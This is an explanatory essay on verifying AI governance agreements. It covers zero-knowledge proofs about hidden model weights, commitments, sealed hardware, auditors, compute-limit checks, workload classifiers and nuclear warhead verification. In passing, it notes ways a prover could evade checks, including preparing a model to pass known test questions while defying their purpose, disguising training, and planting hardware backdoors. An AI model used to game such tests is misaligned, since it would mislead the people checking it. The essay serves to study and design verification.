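# Which AI verification questions can be settled by proof and which need an auditor's judgment

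## Proofs, fixed tests and auditors

In AI verification, one party to an agreement about artificial intelligence checks whether another party is keeping to it. The agreement might cap the computing power used to train a model, require safety tests before release, or forbid certain uses. The parties might be companies and a regulator, or rival states. Much of the thinking comes from arms control. New ways of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

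The literature calls the party being checked the prover and the party that wants assurance the verifier. In a treaty between two states, each state is both. The prover holds valuable secrets: training data, code, and above all a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance also makes a state less secure. An inspector who could read everything would settle most disputes, but could also take the prover's secrets back to their own state.

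For some questions, cryptography and specialised hardware let a prover run an agreed program on private data and assure the verifier that the right program ran on the right data, while revealing only the result. The method needs a predicate, a condition fixed in advance that a computer can evaluate as true or false on given data. "This training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations" can be written as a predicate, but "this model is dangerous" can't, at least until somebody decides what counts as dangerous. Anyone who drafts a verifiable rule therefore has to work out how much of it can be reduced to predicates and who will judge the rest.

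### A proof about hidden weights

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate on claims the auditor chooses, but the company does not want to show the model to anyone.

Suppose a toy model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and approves a claim when *a* times the customer's years with the company is at least *b* times the size of the claim in thousands of dollars. The secret weights are *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. The auditor supplies four old claims and the correct decision on each.

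| Years | Claim ($ thousands) | Correct decision | 3 × years | 2 × claim | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | approve | 15 | 8 | approve |
| 1 | 6 | deny | 3 | 12 | deny |
| 2 | 1 | approve | 6 | 2 | approve |
| 4 | 9 | approve | 12 | 18 | deny |

The model gets one claim in four wrong. If the rule allows an error rate of up to 25%, the company complies, and it wants to prove this without revealing the numbers 3 and 2.

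Cryptographers write such a statement as a relation R(x, w). The public part, x, contains the four claims, the correct decisions and the 25% limit. The private part, w, is called the witness and is the secret data that makes the statement true, in this case the two weights. R(x, w) equals 1 if a model with weights w errs on at most 25% of the claims in x, and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 for weights 3 and 2, but 0 for weights 1 and 3, because that model would deny all four claims, three of them wrongly.

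A proof system for R is a protocol between prover and verifier that ends with the verifier accepting or rejecting. Luck and colleagues list three properties that audits of this kind require:

- **Completeness.** If R(x, w) = 1 and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- **Knowledge soundness.** If the verifier accepts, the prover really does hold a witness w for which R(x, w) = 1. Cryptographers allow for a tiny probability of error here.
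- **Zero knowledge.** The exchange reveals nothing except that such a witness exists.

In the toy case, the auditor learns that the error rate is at most 25%, but not whether the model got any claim wrong or, if it did, which one. The auditor also cannot tell weights of 3 and 2 from weights of 6 and 4.

A verifier can gain confidence in a calculation without seeing it. In one common design, the prover breaks the calculation into many small arithmetic steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones, and encodes the whole list so that a single false step makes the encoding wrong at almost every point. The prover then commits to the encoding, so it can't be changed later. The verifier asks for its values at a few random points and checks that they are consistent. To avoid detection, a cheating prover would have to guess those points before committing. Random masking keeps the revealed values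 from carrying information about the model's weights.

The predicate can also concern properties other than accuracy, and Luck and colleagues give two examples: that a model's rates of favourable decisions for two groups differ by no more than a set amount, and that a model is exactly what a stated training procedure produces from a given dataset. The proof may still reveal some things about the model. Standard systems hide the weights but make the architecture public, for example the number of layers, because the architecture determines the form of the calculation. Cankaya notes this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Producing the proof also takes the prover a lot of computing time when the model is large.

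### Commitments

The toy proof would still let the company invent a pair of accurate weights for the audit and use different ones on its customers. A commitment prevents this. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of some data, which the prover publishes while keeping the data private. It is written com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the data (here the weights) and ρ is a random number that the prover also keeps secret. The scheme must be hiding, so that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different values of m. Hiding requires the random number, because without it an outsider could compute the fingerprint of every plausible pair of small weights and look for a match.

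The public part x now includes com, the witness w includes ρ, and R equals 1 only if the weights pass the accuracy test and are also the weights inside com. When a customer later files a claim, the company returns its decision with a second proof showing that the decision came from the committed weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on this second kind of proof for modern language models, in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Users could then detect a routing service that substitutes a different model to save money, or an attacker who alters the text on its way to them.

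Even with both proofs, the accuracy result covers only the four claims in x, and a proof about a fixed test set does not guarantee good behaviour on new data.

Commitments are also useful without zero-knowledge proofs, because they let a verifier collect evidence now and decide later what to examine. In Cankaya's proposed system, simple devices on a data centre's network cables compute fingerprints of all the traffic and send only those fingerprints to the verifier. Months later, the verifier can pick fingerprints at random and require the prover to feed the original data into a secure environment for checking. The prover fails the check if the data is missing or does not match its fingerprint.

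Random sampling limits how many records the verifier must check. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming each check of a false record detects it. About 2,300 checks give a 90% chance of catching a prover who falsifies one record in a thousand, and this number does not rise with the size of the data centre.

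### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment achieves a similar result in a different way. It is a sealed part of a processor that runs agreed code and signs a statement of what it ran. Chip makers sell this as Confidential Computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how the process is intended to work. Both parties first read a program's code, then encrypt their data and release it only to that program on specific hardware. The hardware runs the program as written, without leaking data. A digital signature then confirms that the result came from that program.

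For the insurer, this means the auditor's test claims can stay secret too. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons a verifier might want this. A test of whether a model could help build biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who knows the questions can prepare a model that passes them while defying their purpose. The prover, in turn, worries that secret questions might be used to extract the weights. Baker and colleagues answer that the program can output only a pass or fail, and can run the model on the questions without exposing individual weights. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted an exchange in which each side kept its data from the other.

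A verifier who relies on a zero-knowledge proof has to trust mathematical assumptions, but not whoever built the computer that produced it, while one who relies on a trusted execution environment has to trust the chip. Harack thinks Confidential Computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but doubts that it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Cankaya goes further and advises the field to put little effort into chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a backdoor by changing the chemical doping of the silicon, which adds no circuitry for an inspector to find. Cankaya would have at least three separately sourced computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat every check inside a guarded room and release an answer only when all of them agree.

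### Hard-coded tests, human auditors and AI auditors

All these tools protect a check while somebody carries it out, but they don't determine what the check consists of or who designs it. Baker and colleagues distinguish three options.

A hard-coded test, such as the insurer's accuracy test, is software whose designers specify the entire analysis in advance. Such tests suit both proofs and sealed hardware, but designing them takes much foresight because the software must handle whatever the prover submits, including data arranged to mislead it. Rules about how the prover formats its records can ease the problem. Baker and colleagues develop their technical proposals for hard-coded tests, cautiously assuming that nothing better may be available.

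Human auditors use each result to design the next test. An auditor who found that the insurer's model denied an unusual share of large claims could ask for a breakdown by region, then for the training records behind the worst region. Each answer reveals something about the prover's data, and people remember what they see. Harack points out that nobody can vouch for an inspector as fully as for a piece of code, which all parties can inspect down to the byte.

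An AI auditor also works iteratively, but its operators can wipe its memory afterwards. In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues found it unclear when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough to do this work. Developers have since built working prototypes.

Baker and colleagues treat the use of auditors as a spectrum, set by how much information the auditors receive as intermediate results. This makes the choice between proofs, fixed tests and auditors less sharp than it may seem. At one end, the verifier's auditors receive only a yes or no about compliance, and at the other they receive as much information as they like. In between, they might receive the verdict plus a fixed amount of further information, such as a note of which parts of the prover's declarations deserve a closer look. Auditors who volunteer to be physically isolated could also see more, because they could not pass the information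 on.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a thousand answers carry at most a thousand bits. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up about 1.1 trillion bits, so no auditor could steal it through yes-or-no answers. But one well-chosen question could reveal whether a rival has adopted a particular technique, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits can matter. He also notes that a verifier's device can leak a bit by deliberately malfunctioning, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

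My reading of the spectrum is that it measures only secrecy.

The length of a report does not show how much judgment went into it. An auditor allowed to report only one word can use a great deal of judgment in choosing it, while running a hard-coded test takes none, however long its output.

### The approved list

Cankaya gives an example of where judgment is needed. Suppose states agree that data centres may run only models on an approved list. A program can check whether a model is on the list by comparing the fingerprint of its weights with those on the list, and any two untampered computers will return the same answer. Deciding whether to add a new model to the list requires judgment, as does deciding whether a model's outputs are evidence of a forbidden use, such as a covert influence campaign.

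Negotiators can change which questions need an auditor's judgment. One of Cankaya's sample rules would admit a model if it passed a standard set of evaluations, which turns admission into a fixed test as well. Somebody must still choose the evaluations, set the pass marks, and revise both as models and testing methods change. But people make these judgments when designing the test instead of for each model, so they make them less often and can debate them openly without seeing anyone's weights. The drawback is that a model nobody foresaw gets the same evaluations as all the others.

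### Three senses of "open-ended"

People call a verification question open-ended for at least three reasons, each of which creates a different difficulty for a proof. The insurer example illustrates all of them.

The rule may contain a vague term. If it forbids "unjustified" denials, no program can apply it until someone says what justifies a denial. A definition would make the rule computable, but the rule might then no longer serve its purpose. Baker and colleagues make the same point about AI treaties, where a limit on training operations or a benchmark score may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities.

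The inquiry may be adaptive, with each question depending on the last answer, but adaptivity alone does not prevent formalisation. Interactive proofs are adaptive, since the verifier sends challenges after the prover has committed to an answer, and later challenges can depend on earlier replies. An auditor's program could likewise measure the insurer's error rate in ten age groups, split the worst group into ten, and repeat until it found the worst pocket of errors. Nobody knows beforehand which questions it will ask, but the rule for choosing them is fixed, so "this procedure, run on these weights, ends in a pass" is an ordinary predicate.

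The same reasoning applies, at least in theory, to an AI auditor with frozen weights and fixed instructions. Because the auditor is a program, a proof could establish that it returned "pass" on the committed data, but not that "pass" was the right answer. An inquiry is hard to formalise when nobody can write down the rule for choosing the next question or for recognising a satisfactory reply.

The third difficulty is evidence from outside the committed data. Suppose a former employee reports that the insurer runs a second, undisclosed model for its most expensive claims. The insurer could be cheating even if every proof about the first model is valid, because a commitment covers only what the prover chose to commit to. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and checking that there are no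 undeclared uses. For the second task, they look partly to physical evidence, such as power measurements, and partly to people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Recording devices on every network cable would extend the committed data to everything that crosses those cables, but they would reveal nothing about a building the verifier does not know exists.

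These difficulties call for different remedies. A better definition helps with a vague term but not with a hidden data centre. A better questioning procedure may reveal a flaw in the declared model, but it cannot define "unjustified".

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, November 2026) examines ways of turning the aims of AI governance into specific claims that somebody can check. It sorts the methods of checking into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. These categories fit the distinctions above fairly well. Oversight corresponds most closely to auditors and institutions, proof to cryptographic statements about committed data, and infrastructure to sealed processors, network devices and guarded data centres. The United Nations' *Verification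 of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, makes a comparable division. It lists audit trails that are difficult to falsify, hardware that attests to what developers did, and protections for whistleblowers, and adds that developers' own reporting does not replace external oversight.

The approved-list rule would draw on all three approaches. A panel of experts would examine each new model and decide whether to admit it to the list. Devices in the data centre would record fingerprints of its computers' work. For a random sample of that work, the operator would prove that the panel had admitted the model used, without disclosing the model's weights or customers' data. These proofs would be valid even if the panel was wrong about the model.

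## A compute limit on a declared training run

Suppose an agreement caps declared training runs at X arithmetic operations. "This run used fewer than X operations" is a ready-made predicate, because nobody has to interpret it once the parties have agreed how to count. Executive Order 14110 set a rule of this kind in the United States from October 2023 until January 2025, requiring developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. Baker and colleagues point out that whether such a limit serves its purpose is a separate question.

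### Counting the operations

The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model makes a forward pass to predict what comes next, which uses each weight in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass calculates how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more operations per weight.

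Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 6% of the former American threshold. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day at 16-bit precision. The run would take 10,000 of these chips at least a week.

The agreement has to say what N and D include. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, has about 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each, so counting all of them would make the compute total 25 times as large. Negotiators would also have to decide whether abandoned attempts and later fine-tuning count. Once the parties have made these choices about the rule, a program can calculate the total.

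Proving that a run's declared total is below the limit takes almost no computation. Nearly all the work is in showing that the total is correct. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system that proves a hidden 32-bit number is below a public cap. On one ordinary processor core, producing a proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1 millisecond. In units of 10²⁰ operations, the example run is 60,000 and the limit is 1,000,000, so both fit in 32 bits.

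### From training records to a checked total

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a transcript of every large training run. It would contain the settings, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. A verifier could check a compute claim against such a transcript in five steps:

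1. **Commit to the plan.** Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the settings and the ordered data. The starting weights come from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so the verifier can confirm that the count starts from zero.
2. **Commit to the results.** During training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of each checkpoint.
3. **Draw a sample.** Once all the fingerprints are fixed, the verifier picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
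4. **Check each segment.** A computer that both sides trust loads the first checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Alternatively, the developer proves in zero knowledge that the first leads to the second.
5. **Add up.** A program confirms that the segments form an unbroken chain, totals their operations and compares the total with X.

The early commitment matters because the developer does not yet know what weights the training will produce, so it cannot choose data to fit them. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend this to forms of reinforcement learning that generate their training data during the run.

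Sampling limits the work in the fourth step, as it does for network records. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all, however long the run is.

The amount of computation those checks require depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. Suppose the example run processes 10 million tokens per step, and so takes a million steps, with a checkpoint after every ten. That makes 100,000 segments, and re-running 300 of them repeats 0.3% of the original computation. But Shavit warns that a checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes, and at one terabyte each, the checkpoints would fill 100 petabytes. Saving one every 100 steps would cut the storage to 10 petabytes, but 300 checks would then repeat 3% of the computation.

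A clean sample bounds the share of false records but not the number of hidden operations, because a segment that fails to reproduce could stand for any amount of undeclared work. The share helps bound hidden operations when each record covers a known period on known chips, since a chip can do only so much in an hour. Cankaya's network devices could help tie records to chip time, because both sides note when each fingerprint arrives. If fewer than 1% of these records are false, the false ones cover only about 1% of the chip time. An error of that size doesn't matter for a run declared at 6% of the compute limit, but it could put a run declared at 99.5% over it.

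### Re-running a segment

Re-running a segment will rarely reproduce the stored numbers exactly. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how much other work the server is doing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it always output the most probable token.

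One response is to tolerate small differences. Shavit describes a check that passes if the distance between the stored and recomputed weights is below a tolerance ε. For inference (running a finished model), Karvonen and colleagues set the tolerance by running the declared model on trusted hardware and measuring how much honest runs differ. They flag any output that differs by more. With 300 tokens of output, their method almost perfectly detects a provider who has compressed the model to four bits per weight.

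Cankaya prefers to remove the tolerance, because any margin left for harmless noise could also carry hidden information. He would have the prover record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many inputs were processed together. An evaluation computer could then repeat the arithmetic in its original order, even on different hardware. He has demonstrated this for inference with a 4-billion-parameter model.

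A compute limit needs an auditor's judgment only after a check has failed. When a recomputation gives the wrong answer, the cause could be a false record, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on stages of further disclosure and investigation, ending in a finding of either error or malice.

### What proofs about language models establish, and what they cost

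In 2023, Shavit set cryptographic proofs aside as far too inefficient for large training runs. They now require much less computation, but most of the progress has been in proofs about inference, which don't show how many operations a training run used.

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, proves that a committed model produced a claimed output in one forward pass. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves a more exact statement about a whole reply: every token follows, bit for bit, from the prompt, the committed weights and a random seed that the provider did not choose. To give "bit for bit" a definite meaning, Solberg replaces the model's rounded arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the provider must actually serve that version. On a standard text collection, its most likely next token matches the original model's 86.3% of the time. Solberg compares Sable with FlashProve,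 Anthropic's system. By default, a FlashProve proof establishes only that one token is the committed model's most likely continuation of a passage, but it keeps the weights hidden.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call their system a proof of training, but it proves a statement about the finished model:

v = L(f(S))

Here S is a set of test texts, f is the committed model, and L is a scoring formula the auditor chooses, such as the average error in predicting the next token. The proof establishes that the model scores v on S. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals S, so it cannot tune the model to the test. Liang and colleagues leave the training process out of the statement, so the computation needed for a proof does not grow with the number of training steps. For the same reason, the proof provides no evidence of how many steps there were. A developer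 could use zkLLMPoT to show that a model is good at predicting medical text, but not that its training stayed under 10²⁶ operations.

Other researchers have proved training steps directly. Kaizen, a 2024 system, proves complete steps, including the backward pass and the weight update, for a small image-recognition network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers steps that adjust only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a language model whose own weights stay fixed.

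| System | What an accepted proof establishes | Model and input | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | The committed model gave this output | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | This token is the model's most likely continuation | 401 billion parameters (16 billion in use), 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | Yes |
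| Sable (2026) | Every token of this reply follows exactly | 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The committed model scores v on these texts | 13 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 131 s | Yes |
| Kaizen (2024) | This training step was correct | 10 million parameters | 882 s per step | Yes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | This adapter update was correct | Small adapter, 2,048 tokens | 16.8 s per step | Yes |

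The times are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware, and Liang and colleagues calculated theirs by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic data. Some systems also need extra time to create the commitment (986 seconds for zkLLM), but the developer can reuse it for later proofs.

Software and hardware can affect proving time more than the size of the model does. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, took 526 seconds on 32 processor threads. Solberg's proof, run on a graphics chip, covered 256 times as many tokens from a far larger model in less than a fifth of that time.

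Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 41 to 50 times that of the inference, or about 6.4 cents for the 4,096-token request. In exchange for the low price, each Sable proof exposes some values from inside the calculation, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable for models whose weights are already public.

Sampling keeps the computing needed for proofs manageable for inference. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, and assumes each proof takes as long as zkLLM's. A hundred chips set aside for proving could check about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as much computing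 per proof, if zkLLM's computing needs keep growing with model size as they have so far.

Training is harder to prove. At Kaizen's speed, proving a million steps one after another would take 28 years, even for its tiny network. Proving a random sample of 300 steps would take about three days. At the speeds reported in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proving 300 adapter updates would take under an hour and a half.

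Liang and colleagues consider it impractical, with current techniques, to prove every backward pass of a large language model. If a future system could prove full training steps using fifty times the compute needed to run them, roughly Solberg's figure for inference, proving 300 of the example run's 100,000 segments would take 15% as much compute as the run itself. Re-executing those segments would take only 0.3%, so proofs would mainly suit parties who cannot agree on a computer to trust with the training data.

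### Classifying workloads from hardware readings

Some evidence about training comes from the chips rather than the developer's records. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to tell from routine hardware readings whether a chip is training a model. Nvidia chips report these readings without slowing down. They recorded nine of the readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data transfer rate. None contains any of the model's weights or training data.

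The dataset covers 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering. The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees whose combined votes give a probability that the chip is training. On runs not used to build it, it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. Power draw was a valuable signal, which fits the arithmetic behind the factor of six, because training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens.

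A low error rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose the same rates hold at a data centre that runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. The classifier would flag 99 of the training jobs and about 300 of the others, so three flags in four would be wrong. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the classifier will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low threshold and a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers to choose a high one.

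This classifier is fixed, so anyone who runs it on the same readings gets the same answer. A developer could also prove in zero knowledge that a committed set of readings scored below the threshold. But a low score doesn't prove that no training took place. The error probability of a cryptographic proof applies to every prover, however dishonest, as long as the underlying mathematical assumptions hold. Solberg calculates this probability at about 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable. Random sampling misses violations more often, but the verifier can calculate how often from the number of checks, whichever records the prover falsified.

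The classifier's error rate has no such guarantee, because it is an average over workloads that the researchers chose. When they left the hardest kinds of disguised training out of the classifier's training data and then tested it on them, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Running the classifier again on the same readings would not correct these errors.

People exercise judgment when they label the examples, select the features and set the threshold, but not while the classifier runs. A flag is evidence that helps an auditor decide where to look. The auditor could then ask what the job was for and request its records, and might find an innocent explanation that no power reading could reveal. A verifier could also use flags to choose segments to re-execute in addition to the random sample.

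### Whether the record is true and complete

The classifier works only if the readings are genuine, and Rahman and Tajdari's result holds only if hardware protects the readings from tampering. Training records raise the same problem. Gopalakrishna's example is a trading program that proves a client's order is below a cap without revealing the amount. The proof applies to the amount the program committed to, which may differ from the amount in the client's account records. Gopalakrishna addresses this by tying each proof to a signed statement from sealed hardware, which certifies that a particular program read the value. He has tested the method with a mock signing authority. The verifier still has to trust the program that read the value, the hardware it ran on and the database it read from.

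For a training run, the original source of evidence is the chips that did the work. In Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments. An inspector who later finds a fingerprint can demand the training transcript that leads to it. This ties the transcript to weights that were on the chip, but Shavit could not find a way for the verifier to confirm that the transcript produced those weights and that the developer did not construct it afterwards to arrive at the same numbers. He defined a solution as a test that genuine transcripts almost always pass and that would cost too much to fool. The methods available in 2023 were rules of thumb, and researchers had already defeated some of them.

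A transcript can also be accurate but incomplete, because it describes one run and the developer may have carried out others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a partial remedy called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and the centre shows that too little chip time remains for a violation. For example, 20,000 H100s provide 1.8 million chip-days over 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs at least 1.16 million. If checked records account for 700,000 chip-days of other work, only 1.1 million remain, which is too few for a run of that size, so the verifier does not need to know how they were used.

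Compute accounting covers only chips that the verifier knows about. Shavit proposes keeping a register of chip owners, starting from the small number of factories that can make advanced chips, and sending inspectors to a random sample of the chips. He calculates that inspectors would need to examine 60 chips a year out of 100,000, or about 6,000 out of 10 million, to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. The number of inspections rises with the total number of chips because a run of fixed size uses a smaller share of them.

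By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features Shavit's scheme requires, and he doubted that governments could find them all. If a developer used such chips for a second, undeclared run, a proof that the declared run took 6 × 10²⁴ operations would still be valid.

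## Nuclear warheads and the comparison with a reference object

A compute limit is already a number, but negotiators of nuclear arms cuts face the question of whether a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, which looks much less like arithmetic. A weapons designer could probably answer it by opening the container and looking, but no state would let a foreign designer do that.

Agreements between the United States and Russia have avoided the question. Inspectors counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and attributed an agreed number of warheads to each, as Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. The most recent agreement, New START, expired on February 5, 2026. A future treaty might limit all warheads, including those in storage. Inspectors would then have to check each warhead, because a state could otherwise hand over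 a convincing fake for dismantlement and keep the real one.

### Attributes and templates

Physicists have developed two ways to turn the question into a fixed test. In the attribute method, the parties agree on measurable properties that a warhead should have and set a threshold for each. Russian scientists, with support from two American weapons laboratories, built a system called AVNG whose test is a predicate with three parts:

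plutonium is present, and its mass exceeds 2 kg, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1

The ratio distinguishes weapons-grade plutonium from other kinds. The Russian scientists demonstrated AVNG to a joint audience at Sarov in 2009, using several kilograms of plutonium. An American system shown to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000 tested six attributes, including the plutonium's age and the object's symmetry.

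Experts have to choose the attributes and thresholds, and Yan and Glaser report that there is no consensus on the exact values. Publishing a threshold also helps an owner cheat. The US government has said that, hypothetically, 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a nuclear device. If a warhead contained 4 kg, its owner could remove almost half and still pass a test with a 2 kg threshold. Glaser, Barak and Goldston make the general point in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the thresholds are fixed, the owner knows exactly which diversions will go undetected. A threshold closer to the true mass would catch more cheating but would also reveal more about the design.

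With the template method, inspectors don't have to define a warhead. They compare each object with a reference, sometimes called the golden warhead, that they already accept as genuine. An instrument measures a "fingerprint" of each, and the object passes if the two agree within a set tolerance. Yan and Glaser describe this method as generally harder to cheat than the attribute method and better suited to checking many warheads of the same type. The attribute method works better for a mixture of types.

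A fingerprint can be crude. The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, counts gamma rays in 16 energy ranges. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a system that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas had used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in containers. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) lists the tolerance for each range, including 1% for the range that contains the main signal of uranium-235 and 20% for one containing a signal from americium, which varies between plutonium samples. The comparison leaves out two ranges, one because it is too sensitive to small calibration errors and the other because its signal also varies.

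### Information barriers

Both methods require measurements that would reveal secrets if the inspector saw them. An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that analyses the measurements automatically and displays only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

In 1988, Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed an early version called Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET). It used a high-resolution gamma-ray detector, and American agencies tried it on warheads and components during exercises in the 1990s. Sandia developed TRIS between 1999 and 2001. TRIS has one processor that analyses the secret gamma-ray data and a second that runs the keypad and display. The second processor receives only approved messages from the first. Its memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

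The inspector also needs a reason to believe the display. Under two earlier missile treaties, inspectors brought their own equipment, but Seager expected future inspectors to rely on equipment supplied by the host, the state that owns the warheads. He describes three safeguards:

- **Software.** The inspector can read all the source code. During an inspection, the inspector enters a key, and the processor computes a fingerprint of its software from that key. The result must match the one from an identical processor whose software is known to be correct.
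- **Casing.** The processor sits in a welded steel case. A ten-minute scan with electric currents can reveal holes that someone has drilled and repaired, even if they are invisible to the eye.
- **Template.** Host and inspector each contribute random numbers to a key that signs the reference measurement. A later check of the signature shows whether anyone has changed the template, much as a commitment fixes a model's weights.

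Tests at Pantex showed that TRIS could reliably identify several types of weapons and components. Yan and Glaser still consider trust in such equipment a serious obstacle. Inspectors worry that a hidden "trapdoor" could make the system pass a fake, and hosts worry that a hidden channel could leak the weapon's design.

Chinese researchers have proposed an information barrier built around a neural network. According to TASS's *China unveils world's first AI system to detect nuclear warheads*, they trained it on millions of simulated components, some containing weapons-grade uranium and others containing lead or less enriched material. Both sides could write, train and check the network together, then seal it before using it on real warheads, according to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025). This would give both sides some control over the software, but the network's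 accuracy on a real decoy would depend on how closely the simulated decoys resembled it, as with the classifier that looks for hidden AI training.

### The 2014 zero-knowledge protocol

Glaser and Goldston, both at Princeton, and Barak, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, looked for a way to avoid recording the secret data at all. Their best-known paper on this is *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014.

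Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number, N, without revealing N. She prepares two buckets and says that each already holds 100 − N marbles. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both contain 100, he has evidence that the cups matched but has learned nothing about N.

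In the warhead version, the marbles are neutrons and the buckets are bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place, so a tube can already contain bubbles from an earlier exposure when an inspection begins. The detectors have no electronics to hack.

The inspection has six main steps:

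1. **Choose the reference.** The inspector selects a warhead at random from a deployment site. Guards and seals protect it on the way to the inspection, where it and the test object are both in closed containers.
2. **Agree on a total.** The parties set N_max, the number of bubbles a detector would record with nothing in the neutron beam.
3. **Choose the view.** The inspector announces how to orient the containers and where to put the detectors.
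4. **Preload the detectors.** The host, working alone, prepares two arrays of detectors. If a genuine warhead should add N_exp bubbles at some position, the detector for that position starts with N_max − N_exp.
5. **Assign the arrays.** The inspector decides at random which array to use with the reference and which with the test object.
6. **Expose and count.** Both objects receive the same number of neutrons. If they match, every detector ends with about N_max bubbles.

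Suppose N_max is 1,000 and a genuine warhead adds 400 bubbles at one position. The host preloads 600, so the total is 1,000. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 600 bubbles, for a total of 1,200. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, the square root of 1,000, so an excess of 200 stands out.

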